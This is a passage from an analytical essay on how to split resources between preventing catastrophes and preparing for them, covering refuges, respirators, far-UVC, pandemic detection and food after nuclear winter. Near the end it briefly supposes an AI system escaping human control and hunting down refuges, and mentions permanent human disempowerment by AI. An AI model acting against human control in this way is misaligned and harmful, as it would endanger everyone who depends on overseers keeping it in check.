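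There is little evidence on whether people behave as the model predicts. *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, describes a pilot experiment with seven students at the University of California, Berkeley, who played in two pairs and one group of three. Each game lasted 150 rounds of five seconds, with an attack about every third round. The students could adjust their protection and self-insurance, but the experimenters did not tell them how many others were playing, what those players chose or how the payoffs worked.

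None of the three groups settled on an equilibrium that the model predicts. One pair kept changing strategy. The other pair reached high levels of protection, but both players kept buying a lot of self-insurance even though few attacks succeeded after round 50. In the group of three, two players moved towards self-insurance with little protection, while the third never adapted to their low protection. This result loosely fits the prediction, but groups this small cannot show what a hundred actors would do. Because protection and self-insurance cost the same, the experiment also did not test whether people would give up a cheaper shared solution for a private one.

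### Redundancy and refuges

Only one backup in a set has to work, whereas prevention fails if any actor does. Suppose that ten refuges each have a 30% chance of surviving a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 97%. By contrast, if preventing a catastrophe required restraint from ten actors who were each 30% reliable, the chance of success would be about six in a million.

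Redundancy makes survival a best-shot good. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of a document stored on many computers, which stays available as long as one of them still works. Similarly, the builders of the ten refuges don't need to agree with one another, and most of the refuges can be of poor quality. But this redundancy secures the survival of at least one refuge, not of most people. On average, seven of the ten would be lost along with everyone in them.

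In *Existential Risks* (2015), the philosopher Karim Jebari argued for refuges as protection against extinction risks that nobody has foreseen, for which a government cannot design a specific remedy. Engineers protect against unforeseen failures by adding safety barriers, and Jebari proposed isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges as a barrier for humanity. People would live in them continuously, so the refuges would work even if the catastrophe came without warning.

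Islands could serve the same purpose without anyone having to live underground. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared twenty island states by location, population, resources and society. Australia ranked first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest well behind. An island government can close its own borders without a treaty, and its people already have the farms, power plants and hospitals that a purpose-built refuge would have to provide for itself.

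Nick Beckstead was more doubtful in *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015). Governments already have bunkers, submarines spend months at sea, and some peoples live with little outside contact. A new refuge makes a decisive difference only if the catastrophe spares it but kills all of these people or leaves them unable to rebuild. Beckstead thought few of the usual scenarios fit that description.

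With the earlier numbers, a first refuge with a 30% chance of survival raises the chance that someone survives from zero to 30%, but an eleventh raises it only from 97.2% to 98.0%. If existing bunkers, ships and islands already amount to ten such refuges, a new one adds less than one percentage point. It could still be worth building if the alternative is extinction, but the case for it is much weaker than it might seem from the 97% figure. The small gain is also a reason to improve places that already have people and food, as island research proposes, rather than dig new shelters.

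*The Four Pillars* reports that Finland and Switzerland have bomb shelters for all their citizens, which are also built to keep out biological and chemical agents. Each country made that decision on its own. The shelters could protect millions of people for as long as their food lasted, though that is only about 0.2% of the world's population.

### Protective equipment against engineered pandemics

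Most people would have to survive an engineered pandemic outside refuges. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie uses a thought experiment to explain why he thinks they could. Ten people sit in ten connected boxes, an attacker infects the first, and a defender tries to save as many of the others as possible. The defender may be unable to help the first person but can wall off the rest. Walls and good filters stop a pathogen whether a state, a cult or a laboratory accident released it.

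Snyder-Beattie accepts that attackers can spend far less than defenders. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, for well over $1 billion. He estimates that this was 1,000 to 10,000 times what it might cost to produce such a virus. The ratio is alarming if each new pathogen needs its own vaccine, but it matters less for filters and walls, which a city can buy once and use against many pathogens.

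Vaccines may also come too late. Esvelt explains that researchers can design one within a day of reading a virus's genome, but testing, production and distribution take much longer. G7 governments have set a target of 100 days. One hundred days after scientists in South Africa sequenced the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, it had infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans. Esvelt therefore wants defences that prevent infection to be in place before an outbreak, and to go first to workers who provide food, water, power, policing and health care.

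Estimates of the number of these workers vary. *The Four Pillars* cites a range of 12 to 45 million for the United States. Esvelt's list comes to about 10% of the population, or 34 million people, and the Federation of American Scientists uses 50 million. *The Four Pillars* sets a target of 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, or about $17 each. At what the Federation gives as the usual price, $20 to $40, they would cost $600 million to $1.2 billion. Snyder-Beattie hopes for $5 to $10 each, or $150 million to $300 million in total. He expects the savings to come from cheaper silicone, a simpler design and much larger production runs.

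Even the highest of these figures is small compared with other defence spending. At $10 each, a respirator for every American would cost about $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over twenty years. Snyder-Beattie says the country spends about $10 billion a year on missile defence. A twenty-year lifetime is optimistic, since the Federation of American Scientists gives ten years for the facepiece and five for the filters. Those lifetimes would more than double the yearly cost. The Federation also says reusable respirators take up about 1.5% of the warehouse space that an equivalent stock of disposable ones needs.

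Whether such a respirator is good enough depends on the pathogen. ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, cites a 2024 analysis by Blueprint Biosecurity and Gryphon Scientific. The analysis found that disposable N95 masks would not keep indoor workers safe in a pandemic as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. They would need reusable respirators, powered ones or newer designs.

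Esvelt's figures for measles show how much difference respirators make. Someone who shares a small room with a patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious doses. A simple reusable respirator would let through about 100 of these, and a powered one, which uses a battery-driven pump to push filtered air into the mask, between one and six. If both people wore simple respirators, and the patient's filtered exhaled breath, about one dose would get through, so two cheap respirators would do at least as well as a single powered one. Esvelt warns, however, that estimates of infectious doses are very imprecise.

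Esvelt thinks the best equipment for this purpose does not exist yet. It would be comfortable enough to wear all day, leave most of the face visible and keep working if the wearer lifted it to adjust the fit. He estimates that stockpiling and distributing enough equipment for a seventh of the population should cost less than $300 a person, or up to about $14 billion for 48 million American workers. That is many times the cost of a stock of simple respirators. A government could buy simple respirators now and replace them with better models as they expire.

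Snyder-Beattie says that health workers dislike existing respirators because they look frightening and muffle speech, that condensation builds up inside, and that a beard can break the seal. He expects people to tolerate these drawbacks if infection is likely to kill them. That is plausible for a very deadly disease, but less so for one that spreads for weeks before anyone realises how dangerous it is.

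Preparation within a city still needs wide cooperation, but it can work even if some people refuse. Suppose that each infected person would infect three others if nobody wore a mask, and that masks block nearly all transmission in both directions. If two-thirds of people wear masks, an infected person without one can infect only people in the remaining third, or about one person on average. If more than two-thirds wear them, the outbreak shrinks. For a disease as contagious as measles, where one case might infect fifteen people, about 93% would have to wear them. Masks also protect the people who wear them, even if too few others do to stop the outbreak.

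### Cleaner air and earlier warning

People have to take off their masks to eat and sleep, so they also need clean indoor air. Ventilation is the most familiar way to provide it. According to Esvelt, an aircraft cabin replaces its air more than twenty times an hour, which made flying safer during COVID-19 than being in most other indoor spaces. Ventilating ordinary buildings at that rate would be expensive and often noisy.

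Esvelt is more hopeful about far-UVC, ultraviolet light with wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres. It kills viruses and bacteria in the air and on surfaces, but proteins absorb it so strongly that it does not get past the outermost layer of the skin or eyes. Lamps could therefore shine in occupied rooms and reduce infections without anyone changing their behaviour. When Esvelt wrote in 2022, the safe level of exposure was still uncertain, and an American standards body allowed about twenty times as much per day as the international one. Nobody had yet tested how much the lamps reduce transmission among people.

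Esvelt expects employers to install the lamps for their own benefit if safety studies go well. Common infections cost the American economy roughly $300 billion a year, or about $2,000 per worker. The lamps available in 2022 cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres. If ten people work in that space, infections cost their employer at most about $20,000 a year, so the lamps would have to prevent at least half of that loss to pay for themselves. That is unlikely, because many infections happen at home or on public transport. The commercial case therefore depends on cheaper light-emitting diodes, and Esvelt thought their efficiency would have to improve at least fiftyfold. If that happened, buildings would gain a defence against pandemics without any government having to maintain a stockpile.

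Glycol vapours might be quicker to deploy. Propylene glycol is the main ingredient of theatre fog. Snyder-Beattie says the United States makes enough of a related chemical, triethylene glycol, to treat all the country's industrial floor space and some homes. Glycol vapour cut airborne pathogens by a factor of up to 10,000 in tests in military barracks in the 1940s. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of about 30 in real buildings, because fresh air keeps diluting the vapour. He considers it very safe but wants more studies of long exposure. Nobody has worked out how to distribute it in an emergency.

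*The Four Pillars* also proposes teaching people to seal and filter their own buildings. Household insulation might serve as an improvised filter, and a furnace fan could push air through it to keep the pressure inside higher than outside. The goal is for an ordinary group of people to be able to convert a building within two weeks and reduce the pathogens inside by a factor of at least 1,000. This is the most speculative part of the plan, but also one of the cheapest to investigate, since developing and testing the method would cost an estimated $5–10 million a year.

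All these measures help only if people know when to use them. A pathogen that causes no symptoms for months could infect most of the world before anyone puts on a mask. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and other points of entry, and searching for sequences that become exponentially more common. A spreading pathogen produces this pattern even if the pathogen is previously unknown.

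*The Four Pillars* sets the goal of recognising any new pathogen at least a month before it would infect most of the world. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so the system would have to detect the pathogen by the time about one person in a thousand has caught it. The plan puts the initial cost at less than $100 million a year. Esvelt estimates that monitoring all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network at the world's main air hubs might cost tens of millions.

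Detection depends partly on other countries, since a network that shares results will detect an outbreak sooner than a single site, but it does not need every country to take part. A country that tests wastewater from arriving flights can find a pathogen that is spreading in places with no monitoring. Testing at a few well-placed airports could therefore provide a warning for everyone, which makes detection closer to a best-shot good than to a weakest-link one.

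### American plans in 2025 and 2026

Recent American policy has moved some preparation to states and localities. After an executive order of March 2025, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the federal agency that runs the national stockpile, started the nationwide *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program*. It offers advice, planning tools and exercises to states, localities, tribes and territories that want to store their own medical supplies. A growing number already do, including North Dakota, which turned a small store in a garage into a statewide reserve.

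ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the national stockpile concentrates on specialised drugs, vaccines and antidotes that are hard to buy commercially. The stockpile also supplies places whose own stocks run out. Protective equipment is mostly an ordinary commercial product, so much of the responsibility for storing it is likely to fall on states and cities. Those that build good stockpiles have a first line of defence even if others build none. But residents of a state that stores nothing must rely on a federal reserve designed mainly for other purposes.

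Federal spending plans have also shifted towards measures that work against more than one threat. In a budget plan for 2025 to 2029, ASPR (2026) assigns about 65% of the total estimated need to such measures and to emerging infectious diseases. The largest investment against a single threat is for pandemic influenza. The plan also supports adding up to thirteen newly developed products to the stockpile by 2029, but ASPR acknowledges that the stockpile's budget has not kept up with the cost of everything the government says it should hold.

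Broader coverage may not bring more masks or cleaner air. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* says that the federal agencies responsible for these plans have spent most of their collective budget on drugs and vaccines, usually one product for each pathogen, and that each product can take years and cost billions of dollars. It argues that air filtration, far-UVC, glycol vapours and better respirators could be much more cost-effective, but that the agencies' process is poorly suited to buying them.

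Incomplete funding and follow-through are a bigger obstacle than a lack of plans. According to The Republic of Agora (2026), every American administration since 1996 has published a strategy or plan for biological threats, but Congress has fully funded none of them, and no administration has fully carried one out.

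## How to divide effort between prevention and preparation

With limited money, a government has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe and how much on preparing for one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer a simple model for that choice when the aim is to avoid human extinction. In it, the probability p that a particular threat causes extinction within a given period is

p = c × g × e

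Here c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience.

Suppose c = 0.1, g = 0.3 and e = 0.01. Then p is 0.0003, or 0.03%. The table shows how p changes when one factor halves or falls by half a percentage point.

| Factor | Starting value | p if the factor halves | p if the factor falls by 0.005 |
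|---|---|---|---|
| c (prevention) | 0.1 | 0.015% | 0.0285% |
| g (response) | 0.3 | 0.015% | 0.0295% |
| e (resilience) | 0.01 | 0.015% | 0.015% |

Halving any factor halves p, but equal absolute cuts have very different effects. Cutting c by half a percentage point removes 5% of the risk, while cutting e by the same amount removes half of it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to compare relative changes and ask which factor they can halve the most times with the money available.

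They argue for funding all three layers because each has diminishing returns. Suppose the first halving of each factor costs $10 million, and each further halving of the same factor costs twice as much as the one before. A government that spends $70 million on a single layer gets three halvings, which cut p to an eighth of its original value. With the same money, it could halve all three factors once for $30 million and two of them again for $40 million, which would cut p to one thirty-second.

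A small budget may still be best spent entirely on one option. Suppose the government can fund only prevention, which reduces c, and resilience, which reduces e. The first halving of c costs $30 million, and the first halving of e costs $10 million. With $30 million, the government does best to halve e twice and spend nothing on prevention. Prevention is worth adding once the budget reaches $60 million. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend defence in depth only for large budgets.

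They also make an exception for a layer that almost always fails. A large asteroid strike would very likely cause a global catastrophe, whatever anyone did in the following days. Since g is close to 1 and very hard to lower, they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

### When many actors push c towards 1

The same reasoning seems to favour preparation when prevention depends on many actors. With 195 states that are each 99% reliable, halving every state's failure rate lowers c only from 86% to 62%, which cuts the extinction risk by about 27%. To halve c, each state would have to reduce its failure rate from 1% to 0.29%. A stock of respirators that halved the chance of an outbreak becoming global would reduce the risk as much as halving c would, and one government could buy its own share without waiting for the other 194.

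This advantage is smaller if catastrophes can happen more than once. Suppose each of the roughly two violations expected every year starts a separate catastrophe with a 0.3% chance of causing extinction, the product of g and e in the first example. The yearly chance of extinction is then about 0.6%, and halving the failure rate halves it to 0.3%. Prevention is as valuable in this case as it is in the formula when c is small, because each violation it stops removes a separate chance of extinction.

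A high c is therefore weaker evidence for preparation than it seems. It matters most when the first catastrophe changes everything that follows, for example by frightening governments into adopting controls they had previously refused. Otherwise, the comparison depends on how much effort it takes to make violations rarer, which can be a lot when there are many actors, even if preventing each violation would be beneficial.

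### What the formula leaves out

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover how to divide money between different risks, or how the layers affect one another. In their example, travel restrictions during a pandemic are part of the response, but they might weaken resilience by delaying research on a treatment that would make the disease survivable. The restrictions might also make it harder for terrorists to move around.

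One such interaction arises even if the layers never interfere with each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a measure which mainly prevents the more recoverable catastrophes leaves a more dangerous mix, even though total risk falls. Suppose the 10% chance of catastrophe consists of an 8% chance of a milder kind, which leads to extinction one time in a thousand, and a 2% chance of a severe kind, which does so one time in twenty. The total extinction risk is 0.108%. Preventing every milder catastrophe cuts c by four-fifths but lowers extinction risk by only 7%, to 0.1%. A planner who held g and e fixed would wrongly expect extinction risk to fall by four-fifths too.

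The advice to fund every layer can fail against an attacker who adapts. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a defender who splits a fixed budget between prevention and detection. Like preparation, detection reduces recoverable damage to the financial system, but it also drives the attacker towards targets where the damage is irreversible. In the model, once the attacker is capable enough, any spending on detection increases total risk, so the best detection budget is zero. This result depends on the attacker being able to choose between recoverable and irreversible damage, so the ordinary case for spreading the money still holds for hazards such as asteroids and laboratory accidents.

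The formula also treats each threat separately. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that a global catastrophe can weaken all the defences against the next one, so two in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. A regional war could also weaken these defences by making countries less willing to cooperate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether reducing such background dangers would do more good than strengthening the defences against any particular threat.

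### Saving lives and avoiding extinction

Another objection is that the earlier layers deserve more money because they are used more often. With the starting values above, a threat that arose 10,000 times would test prevention 10,000 times, response 1,000 times and resilience 300 times, and would cause extinction three times. This is a reason to favour prevention only if smaller disasters count too. If only extinction matters, halving the chance that any one layer fails has the same effect, reducing three extinctions to 1.5.

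Suppose a contained catastrophe kills one million people, a global catastrophe short of extinction kills one billion, and extinction kills all eight billion. The expected death toll is about 32 million.

| Change | Expected deaths | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 million | – |
| Halve c | 16.1 million | 50% |
| Halve g | 16.1 million | 50% |
| Halve e | 31.1 million | 3% |

Prevention and response are equally valuable on these figures because nearly all the deaths occur in global catastrophes, which both avert. If a contained catastrophe killed 100 million people, prevention would be more valuable, because halving c would still halve expected deaths, while halving g would cut them by only 37%.

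Halving e does little for people alive today, because extinction accounts for less than a tenth of the expected deaths. It matters more to someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would rule out. If extinction were as bad as a trillion deaths, halving e would reduce the expected loss by 45%, almost as much as halving c or g. So people who agree on every probability can still divide the money differently, depending on how much they count future generations.

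Much of the benefit of preparing for a global catastrophe is not reflected in e, which measures only the chance that nobody survives in the long run. Halving the toll of a survivable global catastrophe, from one billion deaths to 500 million, would cut expected deaths by 46% even if e stayed the same. Stores of food and respirators for essential workers are valuable largely because they could reduce deaths in such survivable catastrophes.

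### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

Preparation may itself raise c. A government with a good stockpile might regulate dangerous laboratories less strictly. This would be moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when partly protected from the consequences. The government might also cut inspections to pay for the stockpile.

To see how large such effects would have to be, let L be the harm that a catastrophe would cause. Without preparation the expected harm is cL. Suppose preparation cuts the harm by a fraction d but raises the chance of catastrophe from c to c′. The expected harm becomes c′(1 − d)L, which is still lower than before as long as

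c′/c < 1/(1 − d)

| Cut in harm (d) | Largest increase in the chance of catastrophe | Example, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 11.1% |
| 50% | 2 times | 20% |
| 80% | 5 times | 50% |
| 90% | 10 times | 100% |

Preparation that halves the harm is worth having unless it makes the catastrophe more than twice as likely. Preparation that cuts the harm by a tenth does more harm than good if it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than about 11%. Moral hazard is therefore mainly a problem for weak preparations, including those that look strong but would fail in use, because d is the actual reduction in harm, not the reduction people expect.

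If a single catastrophe is already likely, moral hazard can do less damage. When c is 60%, it cannot double, so preparation that halves the harm cannot increase the total expected harm. For catastrophes that can recur, c should instead be the expected number of catastrophes, which has no upper limit.

The answer can also depend on which harm L stands for. Suppose a respirator programme would halve the deaths in a pandemic and cut the chance that a pandemic causes extinction by 10%, but would also lead governments to take risks that made a pandemic 50% more likely. Expected deaths would fall by a quarter, but the risk of extinction would rise by 35%. The rule also leaves out the cost of preparation, so a measure that passes may still be poor value.

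### Food after a nuclear winter

Researchers have studied in unusual detail the value of preparing for nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. A country that took no part in the war could still face famine. The main proposal is resilient food, meaning food that people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms that grow on dead trees and bacteria that feed on methane.

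In *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2017) put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 0.3% a year, and the chance that such a war would cause mass starvation in the United States at about 20%. These figures imply a 0.06% chance of mass starvation each year, or about one in 1,700. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, to estimate the value of planning, research and development for alternate food. Even at the upper end of their estimates, saving a life would cost $20,000, while Americans typically pay millions of dollars to save one.

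A rough calculation shows why the cost per life saved is so low. If mass starvation would kill 200 million Americans, a 0.06% annual chance means 120,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and raises the chance of feeding those people by five percentage points for twenty years. It would save 120,000 lives on average, at about $830 each. If it raised the chance by only about 0.2 percentage points, the cost would be about $20,000 per life. The cost is low mostly because so many people are at risk, so it doesn't require much confidence that the foods would work.

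In the worst cases, the potential benefit of preparation is very large. *Food Without Sun* (Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) estimates that if the sun were severely blocked, only 10% of the world's population would survive five years on existing food stores, but up to 97% could survive with resilient foods. That would cut deaths by about 97%, so preparation would have to make such a disaster thirty times as likely to cancel the benefit. But if the plans had only a one-in-ten chance of working, they would cut deaths by about 10% on average, and a relative increase of 11% in the chance of war would cancel the benefit. Food plans may not make war more likely at all.

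*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compared resilient foods with work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most tasks. One version of its model took some inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. That version gave about 98% confidence that the next dollar would do more for humanity's long-term future if spent on resilient foods than on AGI safety, and about 84% confidence that the same would hold for the hundred-millionth dollar.

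Three reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, gave the paper overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The most critical reviewer called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could remove about 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war, because the model seemed to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and supplying the raw materials, and was based on food distribution surviving the war. The reviewer also objected that the paper did not discount future costs and benefits, that a quarter of the survey's respondents were its own authors, and that a mediocre food programme could look excellent beside a poor AI programme. The authors replied that their figure covered only work done before a disaster, but agreed it was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

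How much this matters depends on the comparison. If the $100 million programme in the rough calculation cost ten times as much, it would still save American lives for about $8,300 each, far less than the country usually pays to save a life. But a tenfold error could easily reverse a comparison with other charities or with other ways of protecting the long-term future.

### Later estimates

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which compares charitable causes, estimated in its *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* that a trial of a single resilient food would be about 14 times as cost-effective as the top charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. It also found a 53% chance that the trial would do less good than those charities. The first figure is an average, and a small chance of an enormous benefit can raise an average well above the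 most likely result. CEARCH expected its estimate to fall with further research, because a project that looks best in a first comparison often does so partly because of errors in its favour.

Even the method of averaging forecasts made a large difference. Suppose one expert puts the chance of nuclear winter at 10% and another at 0.1%. The simple average is about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the two odds and takes the square root, gives about 1%. If the second expert's estimate falls to 0.01%, the simple average barely changes, while the geometric mean drops to 0.33%. A commenter on CEARCH's report preferred the geometric mean because it gives more weight to very low estimates. Using it reduced the advantage over GiveWell's charities from 14 times to about 2.5 times.

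In 2024 CEARCH turned from food trials to policy advocacy. It estimated that a campaign costing about $1 million would avert 6,000 deaths on average, or about $170 per death, making it around 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell-recommended charity. The experts it consulted gave two people working for five years a 25% chance of achieving a significant policy breakthrough in one country. At those odds, a breakthrough would have to avert about 24,000 deaths on average to match CEARCH's estimate. CEARCH acknowledges that there is little evidence on how much a breakthrough would improve a government's response.

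CEARCH also reassessed the risk, putting the chance of an event that cools the land by at least 1°C at about one in 400 each year and attributing most of that chance to volcanoes. No treaty or deterrent can stop an eruption, so for this part of the risk c is fixed and preparation is the only option. Most of the expected harm came from cooling of 1°C to 4°C, when governments could prevent many deaths by giving animal feed to people, reducing waste and keeping trade open. CEARCH therefore recommended that donors prioritize advocacy for these measures over further research on new foods.

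ALLFED, which Denkenberger co-founded, disagreed in a reply to CEARCH. It argued that sound policy depends on research, and that moving crops to suitable land should count as resilient food too. It also thought CEARCH had underestimated the danger of nuclear war. CEARCH put the annual chance of a war involving the United States, Russia or China with at least 100 detonations at 0.10%, while ALLFED cited published estimates of nuclear conflict as high as 1% a year. The figures differ partly because a nuclear launch may not lead to 100 detonations.

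Estimates of cooling after a nuclear war depend even more on assumptions about soot than on the number of weapons used. For wars with at least 100 detonations, CEARCH's model gave a one-in-four chance of cooling by more than 0.66°C. That threshold rose to 1.24°C when CEARCH considered only wars with more than 1,000 detonations, and to 3°C when it kept the original range of wars but assumed more soot.

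ALLFED's central scenario is now milder than the one in which 90% of people starve. In 2025 it estimated that a full-scale war between NATO and Russia would put about 30 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Harvests would fall by about 35% because of the climate and by about 20% because farmers lacked supplies such as fertiliser. If the two losses multiply, the world would lose nearly half its harvest. That would still be a disaster, but survival would depend less on mushrooms and bacteria and more on how people shared ordinary food.

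Independent estimates of the cost-effectiveness of resilient food work vary widely. In *Speedrun: Demonstrate the Ability to Rapidly Scale Food Production*, Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities calculated that trials of resilient food would cost about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed, with a 70% confidence interval of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. ALLFED also lists evaluations by Vasco Grilo, who guessed that the work was about as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, within a factor of ten or so, and by Nuño Sempere, who strongly disagreed with ALLFED's figures but still considered the case for an organisation in this field relatively solid.

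None of these estimates compares food preparations with preventing nuclear war, so they don't show how to divide money between the two. Halving the 0.3% annual chance of war would prevent as many expected famine deaths as halving the 20% chance that war leads to mass starvation. Preventing the war would also save the people the bombs would kill, which is a substantial reason to favour prevention if the costs are similar.

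The costs probably differ, because so few people work on food preparations. ALLFED reports that most funders of work on global catastrophes have moved towards AI and biological risks since 2024, and that it had to halve its programmes and staff in 2025. ALLFED was asking for donations when it wrote this, but nobody disputes that the field is small. Because returns diminish as funding grows, the first few million dollars would probably do the most good.

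Some of that money would go to basic questions. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a research overview, rapid, large-scale action could prevent widespread famine, but nobody has studied what would make such action more or less likely. Researchers also haven't calibrated their crop models to the dim light of a nuclear winter. ALLFED estimates that it could grow crops under those conditions in a rented chamber and publish the results within a year for $100,000.

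## Catastrophes that preparation cannot handle alone

Some useful preparations, such as a city buying respirators, do not require everyone's agreement. But others work only if other countries help, and some catastrophes would overwhelm almost any preparation.

### Catastrophes that reach every refuge

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify extinction risks partly by how each would reach the last survivors. A ubiquity risk is present everywhere people live or plausibly could live. Their examples are a gamma-ray burst (an intense pulse of radiation from space) and a deadly toxin spread through the atmosphere. A sealed shelter might keep a toxin out for a time, but its occupants would have to come out when their supplies ran low. Mirror bacteria that had spread through the world's soil and dust would pose much the same problem. The only form of resilience Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest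 against ubiquity risks is settling other planets, which nobody can do yet.

A vector risk reaches everyone because people carry it with them. The main example is a deadly pandemic that incubates long enough to spread everywhere before anyone reacts. To cause extinction directly, it would also have to reach submarine crews, shelters and isolated peoples, so refuges work comparatively well against it.

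However, when a refuge fills matters a great deal. Suppose a refuge admits 100 people at random when 1% of the population carries the infection without symptoms. The chance that none of them carries it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With ten such refuges, the chance that at least one is free of infection is about 99%. If infections double every three days, about 5% of the population will carry the infection a week later. A refuge that fills then has only a 0.6% chance of avoiding infection, and the chance that at least one of ten avoids it is about 6%. Refuges with permanent residents, as Jebari proposed, avoid this problem.

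An agency risk comes from someone or something that deliberately tries to reach everyone, such as a group of people or an AI system that has escaped human control. Such an agent can anticipate survival plans and act against them, so a public list of refuges would help it. It can also keep searching. Suppose ten refuges each have a 70% chance of escaping discovery each year. After the first year, at least one will almost certainly still be hidden. After ten years, each has only a 3% chance of still being hidden, and the chance that any of the ten is still hidden is about 25%.

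Where resilience is this weak, even unreliable prevention may be the better investment. In the earlier example with 195 states, halving each state's failure rate still cut the risk of a single decisive catastrophe by more than a quarter, whereas a refuge that the catastrophe was certain to reach would not reduce that risk.

### Harm that survival does not undo

A catastrophe can also do permanent damage while leaving some people alive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe habitat risks, which ruin the environment people need, and capability risks, which destroy an ability society needs in the long run. An asteroid strike that stopped crops from growing for ten years would be a habitat risk. After such a strike, a refuge with three years of food would only postpone its occupants' deaths unless they could grow food inside.

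The main capability risk is the collapse of civilisation. A small population might live through a nuclear war but never recover its science or industry. A later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided might then kill the survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it an open question how often such a collapse would be permanent. If permanent collapse is likely, they think strengthening resilience may be particularly important. If survivors would nearly always recover, it makes more sense to concentrate on threats that could overcome the survivors in some other way.

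*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's future and have no realistic way to regain it. This could happen gradually, while everyone stayed alive and prosperous, so food stores and respirators would not help.

Rebuilding after a catastrophe also does not undo the deaths it caused. If only the people in Finland's and Switzerland's shelters survived, and they eventually rebuilt civilisation, preparation would have prevented extinction, but about eight billion people would still have died.

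### Backups that fail together

The 97% chance that at least one of ten refuges survives assumes that they fail independently. But a single fault can disable several backups at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. Suppose all ten refuges use the same air filter, and there is a 20% chance that the filter has a flaw that would make every refuge fail. If it has no flaw, the chance that at least one refuge survives is still 97%. The overall chance is therefore 0.8 × 0.97, or about 78%.

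| Number of refuges | No shared fault | 10% chance of a shared fault | 20% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 5 | 83% | 75% | 67% |
| 10 | 97% | 87% | 78% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 90% | 80% |

With a 20% chance of a shared fault, no number of refuges can raise the chance that at least one survives above 80%. Going from ten refuges to twenty adds only about two percentage points, while halving the chance of the fault adds about ten. Using different equipment also helps. If five refuges used one type of filter and five used another, and each type had an independent 20% chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one refuge survived would be about 89%. The 20% figure is only an illustration, but refuges for unforeseen dangers are especially likely to have faults that nobody has thought of, so varying their designs, suppliers and locations may help more than adding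 refuges.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate the same mistake with a plan for a power cut that is stored on a computer. They also describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the resulting congestion prevented staff from keeping taxiing planes off the runway. The attack disabled a safeguard in Tenerife without damaging any equipment there. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that growing specialisation and dependence between countries may weaken resilience in a similar way.

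Links between actors can therefore help prevention but weaken redundancy. Copying one another can make states more likely to all comply with a restriction, but it makes refuges more likely to all fail.

### Food trade after a nuclear war

Many countries could not feed themselves after a nuclear war, however well they prepared. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, most of them from famine. Their model assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would adapt only to a limited extent. Rivers and colleagues (2024) modelled continued trade together with rapid, large-scale changes to food production, and concluded that the world could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. Because the two studies made different assumptions about both trade and adaptation, comparing their results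 does not show how many deaths trade alone would prevent.

An example isolates the effect of trade. Suppose ten countries with equal populations each need 10 units of food. After the war, four of them harvest 18 units each and the other six harvest 5 each. The total is 102 units, enough for everyone. If all four countries with a surplus ban exports, the other six have only half the food they need, which leaves 30% of the world's people without food. If one of the four keeps selling its surplus of 8 units, the share without food falls to 22%. If three keep selling, it falls to 6%.

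Food trade is therefore close to an aggregate-effort good. Importing countries need many exporters, or a few large ones, to keep selling, but not all of them. Partial cooperation still helps because one exporter's ban does not cancel what the others sell. The example assumes that food goes wherever people need it, but poor countries might need substantial aid as well as trade because they could not afford the prices.

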